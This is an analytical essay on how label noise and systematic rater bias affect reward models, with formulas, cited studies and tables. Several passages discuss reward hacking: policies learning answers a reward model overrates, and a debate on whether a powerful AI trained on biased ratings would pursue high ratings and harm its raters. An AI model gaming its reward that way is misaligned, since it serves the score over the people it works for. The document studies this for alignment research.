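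This result assumes enough ratings for the size of the model. A large network can memorise individual ratings, including their errors, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes for reward models. The result also assumes that the model's input contains the feature that causes the bias. If a recession in the client's town lowers the rating and the input does not mention the town, the effect averages out as long as it is unrelated to the advice. But clients who punish visible failures will lower the ratings of risky investments even if the input omits which investments failed, because risky ones fail more often.

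### Yes-or-no labels

A delayed judgment is often just a yes or a no, as when a client says a year later whether the advice helped. Let η be the probability that a given kind of advice really helped. The false-positive rate ρ₊ is the probability that a client says yes when it did not help, and the false-negative rate ρ₋ is the probability that a client says no when it did. A client can say yes correctly, with probability η(1 − ρ₋), or wrongly, with probability (1 − η)ρ₊. The total probability of a yes is

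η̃ = η(1 − ρ₋) + (1 − η)ρ₊ = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η

A model that predicts the labels well will therefore learn η̃ instead of η. How much this matters depends on the error rates.

If both rates equal τ, each label has the same chance of being flipped. (In the first section, τ was the price of moving away from the original policy.) The formula becomes

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2τ)(η − ½)

With τ at 20%, advice that helps 70% of clients gets a yes from 62%. More data will not bring this back to 70%. But for any τ below 50%, η̃ stays on the same side of 50% as η, so the best yes-or-no decision is unchanged.

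Unequal rates move the threshold. Suppose polite clients say yes to 30% of advice that did not help, while only 10% of those who were helped say no. Then η̃ = 0.3 + 0.6η, which exceeds one half whenever η is above one third. In general, the threshold moves from ½ to

(½ − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

A developer who approves any advice that most clients endorse would approve advice that helps only 40% of them, because 54% endorse it. But politeness does not change the ranking of advice as long as 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ (Youden's index) is positive. Better advice still gets more endorsements, so training a policy to seek high scores would still favor it.

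The ranking can fail when error rates depend on the item. For example, some advice may take so long to work that many of the clients it will help have not noticed a benefit by the end of the year.

| | Pays off slowly | Pays off quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Clients it really helps | 70% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 5% |
| Clients who say it helped | 44% | 61% |

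If clients receive each kind of advice equally often, only 18% of their answers are wrong. But a model trained on those answers rates the worse advice higher and predicts that the slow advice will fail more often than it succeeds.

Label errors can reverse a ranking even when a yes is as likely to be flipped as a no. Suppose one piece of advice helps 90% of clients but is hard to judge, so 40% of its labels are flipped. It gets a yes from 58% of clients. Another helps 70% and is easy to judge, so only 5% of its labels are flipped. It gets a yes from 68%. Both rates are still above one half, so a classifier would correctly approve both, but a reward model would rank them in the wrong order.

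### Correcting for known error rates

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct for wrong labels when the error rates are known and do not depend on the item. Let ℓ(yes) be the loss on the model's prediction if the true answer is yes, and ℓ(no) the loss if it is no. In the notation used here, they replace the usual loss with

- for a recorded yes: [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(yes) − ρ₋ ℓ(no)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
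- for a recorded no: [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(no) − ρ₊ ℓ(yes)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If the true answer is yes, the first line applies with probability 1 − ρ₋ and the second with probability ρ₋. When the two are averaged with these weights, the ℓ(no) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(yes). Likewise, the average is ℓ(no) when the true answer is no. Training with this loss on labels that are sometimes wrong is therefore, on average, the same as training on correct ones. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods in the paper classified more than 88% of new examples correctly.

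The correction makes each label count for more, which also enlarges the remaining noise. When both error rates are 40%, the corrected loss for a recorded yes is 3ℓ(yes) − 2ℓ(no). If the original losses lie between 0 and 1, the corrected loss can lie anywhere between −2 and 3, a range five times as wide. van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, proved bounds in which the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows, but is multiplied by the relative size of the corrected loss. Making up for a factor of five takes about 25 times as many labels. For symmetric flips, the cost in data is roughly

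1 / (1 − 2τ)²

They use this kind of calculation to decide which data to buy. Suppose an expert's label costs £10 and is wrong 10% of the time, while an ordinary rater's costs £1. Multiplying the expert's price by the number of such labels needed to match one error-free label gives an adjusted price of about £16. If the ordinary rater is wrong 30% of the time, their adjusted price is about £6, so their labels are the better purchase. If they are wrong 40% of the time, it rises to £25, and the expert's labels are the better purchase.

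The error rates are hard to estimate in practice, but *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test of whether they are equal. Experts supply cases in which the true probability of a yes is 50%. If the rates are equal, a model fitted to the labels should predict 50% for these cases. With the polite clients above, it would predict 60%, because the prediction moves by half the difference between the two rates. If the experts shared the clients' politeness, they would choose the wrong cases and the test would not detect it.

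*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) helps explain why random flips cancel. For linear models and several common losses, the labels affect training only through the average of each item's features multiplied by its label, +1 for yes and −1 for no. Random flips with probability τ shrink this average to 1 − 2τ times its size but leave its direction unchanged. If clients say yes too often to confident wording, the average's direction shifts towards that feature.

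### Comparisons

The formula for flipped labels also applies when people compare two answers. If the true reward gap between the answers is 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the better one 62.25% of the time. If 20% of their choices are then flipped at random, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6225 = 57.35%, and a reward model fitted to these choices gives a gap of ln(0.5735/0.4265), or about 0.30.

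| Choices flipped | Recorded choices for the better answer | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 57% | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 55% | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.10 | 25 |

The gap shrinks but keeps its sign. A policy trained on the smaller gap will change less, and the developer can compensate by penalizing it less for moving away from its starting point.

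Random flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With 20% of choices flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so the fitted gap between two answers cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, if the model fits that pair exactly. Suppose a poor answer is 3 points worse than a good one, and a dangerous answer is 6 points worse. If people compare each only with the good answer, the fitted gaps will be 1.22 and 1.38. The reward model will give the poor and dangerous answers almost the same score unless people also compare those two directly.

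If errors flip 60% of the choices for one kind of pair, the true gap of 0.5 becomes −0.10. The reward model then scores the worse answer higher, and more comparisons of the same kind make this more likely.

### From probabilities to decisions

Turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision can greatly enlarge a small bias. Suppose the true answers for a group of ambiguous cases are evenly split, but people label 53% of them yes. A model that cannot tell these cases apart will learn a probability of 53% and reproduce the 3-point bias. If it must choose the more likely label, it will label every case yes, and the bias becomes 50 points. The next section describes experiments in which the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found a milder version of this effect.

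More data make this outcome more likely. In a sample of 100 labels, yes will be the majority only about 70% of the time, so the classifier could easily learn to output no instead. With 1,000 labels, yes will be the majority about 97% of the time.

Choosing the more likely label also makes classifiers very resistant to random error. If a piece of advice helped every client but 20% of them mistakenly said no, the classifier would still predict yes every time and be right. Its choices are more accurate than the labels when most labels are right, but less accurate when cases are evenly split and a slight bias decides the choice. A policy that always produces the highest-scoring answer makes the same kind of all-or-nothing choice, whether that answer leads by 0.12 or by 3.

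### Networks trained on mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of how well random errors cancel. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, only about 11% of the labels were right, compared with 10% from guessing, yet the best network recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

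"Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise" suggests that the training updates from random labels roughly cancel within each batch of images, while those from correct labels add up. This works only with enough data. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the dataset had to grow from 22,000 to 510,000 labels, about 23-fold.

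The theory predicts nearly the same increase. Random labels shrink the signal to 1/11 of its size in the first case and 1/51 in the second. If the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, it should rise by a factor of (51/11)², or 21.5. These results suggest that the theory can be a useful guide to how many more labels random error requires, even for neural networks, though two points are not a strict test.

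Rolnick and colleagues also tested less random errors, such as often labelling images of a 4 as 9. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, accuracy stayed close to that with purely random errors until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. In all these experiments, the errors could depend on the true digit but not on the particular image, so none covered a labeller who reads every 7 with a bar through it as a 4. The most common label for those images would be wrong, and a network that learned the labels well would repeat the mistake.

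### Errors that depend on the item

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the human comparisons in the widely used HH-RLHF dataset are noisy. If these errors were random flips, learning from the data would take about 21 times as many comparisons as learning from clean data. But the paper argues that errors are usually more common on complex or ambiguous questions. Some of the 39% may also be differences in taste, which have no correct answer.

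Many experiments still test only random flips. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, follows a standard procedure of reversing a fixed share of comparisons chosen at random. A method can pass this test and still fail on errors that people make repeatedly on the same kind of answer.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead reversed comparisons with a formula based on features such as answer length. They trained a small language model with DPO and checked how often it ranked two answers correctly on a clean test set. Their method, FA-DPO, also estimates the probability that each comparison is flipped and adjusts the loss accordingly. The table shows the results on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the better answer is easy to recognise.

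| Comparisons reversed | Comparisons left correct | Accuracy of DPO | Accuracy of FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

DPO's accuracy falls at nearly the same rate as the share of correct comparisons, as we would expect if the model had learned the reversals along with the preferences. With this much data, random flips at the same rates should have reduced accuracy much less, but the experiment did not include them.

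FA-DPO's success depends on identifying which comparisons are flipped. When it estimates that the probability of a flip is more than one half, it trains the model to prefer the other answer, which reverses a real preference if the estimate is wrong. In this experiment, the estimates came from the same type of formula as the flips, although Xu and colleagues withheld some of the inputs. Their proof that the estimates converge also assumes that the model already predicts true preferences accurately. Real raters' errors may not follow such a formula, and the model may share those errors from the start.

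A filter designed for random errors can do worse than no filter when the errors are systematic. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots to walk and run using comparisons between short sequences of movement. A program made the comparisons and introduced errors that depended on features such as how similar two sequences were or how much force the joints used. RIME, a leading method for filtering out random errors, did significantly worse with some of these error patterns, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. This is probably because the filter picks out labels that do not fit the pattern learned so far, and systematic errors are part of that pattern. But in the walking task, errors linked to joint force were easier to filter than random ones.

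*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each item its own false-positive and false-negative rates. Noisy labels alone generally don't determine these rates. If 44% of clients say the slow advice helped, it may have helped 44%, with everyone answering correctly, or it may have helped 70%, many of whom had not noticed yet, as in the earlier example. Both possibilities produce the same labels, however many clients answer.

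CleanRM therefore uses a small set of trusted labels, which made up 5% of the training data in the main experiments. A small network estimates both error rates for each item and uses them to correct the noisy labels. Training adjusts the estimates until the corrected labels, considered together with the answers' content, resemble the trusted ones as closely as possible. Pan and colleagues then train the reward model with Natarajan's corrected loss, using the rates estimated for each item.

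R² measures how well the reward models predicted clean labels. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all items | Separate rates for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate rates helped on every dataset, and policies trained with the corrected reward models also scored higher on safety tests. But Pan and colleagues introduced the errors artificially and treated the datasets' original ratings as the truth. If the trusted labels contain a bias, CleanRM will learn it.

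CleanRM works with ratings of single answers, which suits delayed judgments because clients usually follow only one piece of advice. Trusted labels would be much harder to obtain. For career advice, researchers might have to follow 5% of clients closely for several years and would still need to decide what counts as having been helped.

### Does robustness to label noise make human bias harmless?

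Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns their ratings faithfully will also learn the errors. He expects a powerful AI that maximises those ratings to kill the raters. The writer Zack Davis has asked why biased ratings should lead to disaster instead of slightly worse performance, given Rolnick's finding that a network can learn digits even with 20 noisy labels for every correct one.

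Rolnick's networks succeeded because the correct label was still the most common one for each digit. Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where raters usually prefer the wrong answer, so fitting a model to more ratings makes it more reliably wrong. The overall error rate isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Most of the damage averaged out in the most extreme MNIST experiment, where about 89% of the labels were wrong, but the ranking was reversed in the example of slow and quick advice, where 18% were wrong.

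A classifier's robustness to label errors is also limited evidence that a reward model will be robust. A classifier succeeds if the right label is the most likely one for each item, but a reward model must also compare items, and it can rank them wrongly even when most labels for every item are correct.

Stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues note that networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise individual noisy examples later. Early stopping can therefore prevent a network from memorising a client's random mistake. But a preference for confident wording is a general pattern, so a network could learn it early. If human errors are as regular as Yudkowsky says, they are the errors that early stopping is least likely to remove.

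The formulas do not show how often most raters are wrong about the same kind of answer. This should be rare for handwritten digits, but long-term personal advice seems closer to the AI safety research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

They also don't show whether a small bias leads to a small loss. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic, since we might lose value only where it is wrong. John Wentworth replies that a slightly wrong model would be fine if it were approximately right everywhere, but that human ratings are far from what people want in many situations.

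Tyre suggests that a huge and varied set of examples might determine every aspect of human values that matters, even if the resulting concept were imprecise. Wentworth thinks an AI system could learn such a concept without pursuing it, and that strong training on ratings would more likely make it pursue high ratings instead. The calculations in this section cannot settle this disagreement because they cover only the scores that a model learns for the kinds of answers in its data, not how it scores unfamiliar answers or what a trained system will pursue.

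Tyre also gives an everyday example of a small flaw in a measure causing trouble. At 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards lighter books that were quicker to read. Page counts may have been a reasonable measure of his reading before he began to choose books by them. Similarly, a policy can learn to produce the few answers that a reward model overrates.

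## Models fitted to human judges: noise removed, bias kept or sharpened

A model fitted to many judgments should lose their random error and keep their bias, so it could be more accurate than the people it learned from and still repeat their systematic mistakes. Psychologists tested this decades before anyone trained a reward model, using a method called judgmental bootstrapping. The researcher records an expert's judgments of many cases, fits an equation that predicts them from the facts of each case, and uses the equation in place of the expert. The fitting uses no information about which judgments were right.

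### Clinicians and their equations

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 11 scores from a long personality questionnaire for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. Clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any score alone, so an equation that just adds up weighted scores seemed a poor substitute for an expert.

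Goldberg fitted such an equation to each psychologist's ratings and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, a psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and an equation's predictions correlated 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the equation predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still predicted better in 72% of the comparisons.

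A formula from the 1960s explains where the gain comes from:

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the judge's equation = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnosis. G is the correlation between that equation's predictions and those of the judge's equation, so it measures whether the judge weights the scores correctly. Rₛ measures how well the judge's equation predicts the judge's own ratings, which mostly reflects consistency. C measures valid knowledge that the equations miss, such as patterns among the scores.

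| | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Accuracy of ratings | Accuracy of equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| All 29 psychologists' ratings averaged | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

For the average psychologist, perfect consistency raises accuracy by about 0.07, and losing the knowledge measured by C lowers it by about 0.05. In the second row, averaging the ratings of several psychologists has already removed most of the noise. The equation then has little inconsistency left to remove, and it is slightly less accurate than the averaged ratings.

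Averaging would therefore be better than modelling if a developer could get 29 delayed ratings of every answer. The developer still needs a model for answers that nobody has rated, and an equation fitted to the pooled ratings (0.33) was more accurate than a typical psychologist.

The equations fitted to the psychologists' judgments kept their mistaken weights. The best linear equation for predicting from the scores had an accuracy of 0.46, so removing inconsistency closed only about a sixth of the gap between it and the average psychologist. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will also give it the wrong weight.

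The judges' weights may have contributed little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that linear equations with random weights also beat real judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the figures for Goldberg's patients. Random weights reached an average accuracy of 0.30, almost as good as the psychologists' own weights, and equal weights reached 0.34. Most of the benefit apparently came from applying any sensible rule consistently. This does not carry over to a reward model, because nobody gives it a short list of features with the right signs. It has to learn from the raters whether a confident tone is a good sign.

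### How large the gain usually is

Later reviews found that the gain is common but modest. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a draft meta-analysis, combined 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and equations fitted to those judgments correlated 0.64. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly.

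Many of those tasks came from laboratories, where people learned an artificial rule by practice. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies with feedback or practice, since people rarely get either at work. Across 52 tasks, the average gain in correlation was 0.07, and the equations did better than the people in 42 of them.

| Kaufmann and Wittmann's comparison | Tasks | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
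|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Experts | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Novices | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Objective standard of truth | 33 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Another person's judgment as the standard | 4 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |

Replacing experts with equations fitted to their judgments may not improve accuracy, and in some tasks the equations did much worse. When equations replaced clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, the correlation fell by 0.14 to 0.17. A large neural network might keep more of the clinicians' knowledge than a linear equation does, but it could also learn more complicated biases.

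Karelaia and Hogarth also found no evidence that telling people how each case turned out improved their accuracy, but telling them how the features generally relate to the result did improve it. This gives little reason to expect that raters of advice will become more accurate just by seeing many individual results. It supports showing them how similar advice turned out for a whole group of clients.

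### Bail judges and the "predicted judge"

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared judges with two kinds of model, one trained on what defendants did and the other on what judges decided. It used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether a defendant would wait for trial in jail or at home. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

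The first model predicted this risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not from race or ethnicity. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

Testing whether the model could do better than judges was hard, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that cases reach judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They started with the defendants the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known. They then counted as jailed the defendants the model ranked riskiest, until the total share jailed matched that of the stricter judges. The remaining defendants failed to appear less often than those the stricter judges had released.

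A second calculation estimated the effect of using the model for every case, which required assumptions about defendants whom judges had jailed. It found that the model could reduce "crime", which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Chilton also quotes these figures in *Judges as Referees*.

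The second model, which Kleinberg and colleagues called the predicted judge, is closer to a reward model. They trained it to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, then selected for release those with the highest predicted chance. The model was not trained on who returned to court, yet its decisions were better than the judges'. The judges had met the defendants and heard the lawyers, but Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that inconsistency harmed the judges' decisions more than this extra information improved them.

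A model trained to predict judges' decisions could still repeat their systematic errors. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour from characteristics such as race. A model trained on outcomes would avoid copying these mistakes, but it would have data only on defendants whom judges had released.

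A model's inputs also affect what it copies from human judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict judges' decisions from defendants' police photographs. The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in those decisions. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

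To find out what the network had learned, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in their predicted chance of jail, and asked people to describe the differences. People said the faces more likely to avoid jail looked better groomed and wider or rounder. In a separate experiment, volunteers playing the judge were more lenient towards faces that the researchers had randomly altered in these ways. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the effect of faces reflects judges' errors, not real differences in risk.

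A model given only the case file mostly averages out judges' reactions to untidy defendants, because its input does not show who is untidy. A model that is also given the photograph can learn the reaction, and it will then predict judges more accurately but may make worse decisions. Similarly, a reward model's input is the whole answer, including its tone and length, so it can learn raters' reactions to these and predict raters more accurately without judging answers better.

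### Predicting what people conclude after more time

The predicted judge estimates what a judge would decide today. A developer training on delayed judgments may instead need a model of what people would conclude later. In the slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans describes an agent that takes the action people would approve of most after slow judgment.

Evans and colleagues collected fast and slow judgments in an early attempt to build the necessary dataset. In a typical estimation puzzle, participants had to judge, without looking up the answer, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could use a search engine for the political statements. About 600 people took part in each task, but the typical participant answered only five questions.

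Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithms, to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. In the hardest version, only about 3% of the answers in the training data came with a slow judgment. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting the slow probabilities, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Political statements | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
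| Best algorithm, all slow judgments available | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Same algorithm, about 3% available | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| The correct answer, with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| People's average probability, given the correct answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The fast judgments were useful. On the estimates, the algorithm kept 60% of its advantage over always guessing 50% even when nearly all slow judgments were missing. But the advantage was small, and the best algorithm ignored the question's wording and the participant's identity. It pooled other people's answers to the same question, so it could not have predicted judgments of a policy's new answers.

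In the fourth row, an algorithm that gave every correct answer with certainty predicted people's judgments worse than one that always answered 50%, because people were unsure or mistaken. Training a model to predict slow judgments will teach it these doubts and mistakes along with whatever people worked out.

Evans and colleagues blamed their dataset for much of the disappointing result. Extra time had only a small effect, each participant answered too few questions, and the algorithms could not learn what made a question hard from fewer than 2,500 examples per task. They recommended tasks in which each extra bit of work improves the answer. They also tried asking researchers how useful machine-learning papers were to their own research, which is closer to rating advice, but too few volunteers took part.

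Language models understand questions far better than those algorithms, yet even the best one matched only 60% of the experts' choices in *TASTE*. Letting a model reason for longer does not seem to imitate slow human judgment. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no model whose cognitive biases reliably shrank as its reasoning grew. Models showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, in the same direction as people, but four of the other five biases tended to run in the opposite direction from the human ones. A model like this could not stand in for either a quick human judge or a careful one. A one-line instruction to repeat the anchor before answering did reduce anchoring.

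Discussion between models can also reinforce their initial leanings, as it tended to do in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026). The paper had language-model agents play the leaders and advisers in experiments that researchers had run with people. The agents rarely changed their main position, even after acknowledging another's argument. Human participants treated deaths as a strong sign that an adversary had acted on purpose, while the agents focused on the words "without further information" and urged caution.

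More time can also shift people's judgments systematically, not just make them less noisy. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), people who have to wait before judging whether someone broke a rule rely more on its literal wording. One explanation is that the delay lets them suppress an immediate moral reaction. Whether waiting removes a bias or adds one depends on whether the rule's wording or its purpose matters more. A model could predict the delayed judgments perfectly without settling that question.

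### Strong models with weak teachers

A language model can also beat its teachers because it already knows more than they do. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on these imperfect labels. They then measured

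performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap on ordinary language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It seemed to learn from the labels which task to do, then used its own knowledge to do it. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Reward models perform this same task, so the successes on other tasks are weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem.

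The main obstacle was imitation. A student trained to match its teacher can also learn to predict the teacher's mistakes, and in some experiments its accuracy rose and then fell during a single pass through the data. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for sticking to its own confident answers:

loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with the teacher + α × disagreement with the student's own yes-or-no answer

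Adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's labels, raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks to nearly 80% when teacher and student were furthest apart. The term helps when the student's confident disagreements are correct, but it reinforces any bias the student shares with the teacher.

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of a weak model's errors. They warned that human errors may be easier to copy, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and can already predict human mistakes. GPT-4 probably had not learned to predict the particular mistakes of a small model.

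Two studies from 2025 help explain when a student can avoid inheriting its teacher's errors. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Yijun Dong and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model of this kind of training. The student inherits the teacher's random error where both rely on the same features, but error from features that only the teacher uses averages out as the number of labels grows. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in experiments that students gained more from teachers whose knowledge complemented their own. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which fits the correlated errors of AI judges on RewardBench. Replacing human raters with a strong model could therefore remove the most useful kind of difference between teacher and student.

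### When people adopt the model's bias

So far, the model has learned from people whose judgment stayed the same. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants that tested what happens when people then learn from the model.

In the first, participants briefly saw 12 faces and decided whether they looked sadder or happier on average. The correct answers were evenly split, but people initially chose "sadder" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "sadder" 65% of the time. When they trained the same kind of network on correct labels, the bias largely disappeared, so it came from the human answers. The bias grew because the network turned slightly uneven probabilities into firm decisions, although it did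 not choose "sadder" every time.

New participants then did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. They started with almost no bias, but came to choose "sadder" about 56% of the time. They changed their answer in about a third of cases when the network disagreed with them, compared with about a tenth when another person did. Judgments shifted much less when people interacted only with other people. Participants were often unaware of how much the network had influenced them.

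Another experiment compared the effects of bias and noise. Participants estimated what share of a group of dots was moving right, and saw estimates from one of three programs. The first was accurate, the second always guessed too high, and the third made errors in both directions. The accurate program made people's own estimates more accurate. The biased one made them guess too high, while the noisy one had no such effect, so people, like reward models, learned the systematic error.

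These were quick judgments with immediate feedback from the AI, so the figures may not apply to someone looking back on a year in a new career. But a client who discusses that year with the chatbot that gave the career advice is in a similar position. If the chatbot describes the year too favourably, the client's delayed rating may reflect that description, and the developer will count the rating as independent evidence that the advice was good.

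### Training repeatedly on a model's own labels

A model's labels can also affect later models directly, without first influencing human judgments. For example, a developer might fit a reward model to human ratings, use it to rate new answers, and add these ratings to the data for the next reward model. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when the bias in such a loop stays bounded.

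In one example, people label photographs of female health workers that do not show whether the women are doctors or nurses, and they label two thirds of them as nurses. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If it labels as many photographs as people did, the share labelled "nurse" in the combined data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead chooses labels at random in the proportions it has learned keeps the share at 67%, so it does not increase the bias, though it is less accurate on individual photographs.

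Suppose that in each round, people add m new labels and the model adds k. Let δ be the most by which a trained model's bias can exceed the bias of its training data. However many rounds there are, the model's bias can then differ from that of the human labels by at most

[(m + k) / m] × δ

To see why, let B be the bias of the human labels and D the bias that the data eventually settle at. The model's labels have a bias of D + δ in the worst case, so

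D = [m × B + k × (D + δ)] / (m + k)

Solving this gives D = B + (k/m) × δ. The model adds another δ, which produces the limit above. If δ is 1 percentage point and people supply half of the new labels, the model can add at most 2 points to the human bias. If people supply a tenth, it can add at most 10. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments broadly matched this. Retraining an image classifier was stable, but gender bias grew quickly in a system that described what people in pictures were doing. A language model also produced more toxic and repetitive text with each round, but the increase was much smaller when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most likely text. Some classifiers behaved like samplers even though they always gave their top answer. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly can reproduce the proportions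 of labels among ambiguous examples. Consistent with this, making a language model overfit its data stabilised it.

The limit applies only to the bias the loop adds. If people's original labels are wrong in 10% of cases because they overrate confident advice, even a stable loop keeps that error forever. The theorem also assumes that the items to be labelled always come from the same source, but a policy's answers change as it trains.

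It also assumes that new human labels are as good as the old ones, but Glickman and Sharot's results show that they can be worse. Their network turned a human bias of 3 points into 15, and people who used it shifted by about 6 points, or 40% of the network's bias. If a second network amplified that new bias fivefold, to 30 points, the next group of people would shift by 12 at the same 40% rate. The bias would double each round until it neared its maximum. If people adopted less than a fifth of the network's bias, it would shrink instead. Glickman and Sharot did not run a second round, and people might stop trusting a network that labelled almost every group of faces sad. A developer who relies on fresh human ratings to keep such a loop stable should still collect some from people who have not used the model.

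## Optimising against judgments: how small biases grow

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on answers that the original policy wrote. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, and a high score is more likely than an average one to be too high. Training can also lead the policy to write answers that are rare or missing in the preference data, as Liu and colleagues point out. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a trained policy's answers.

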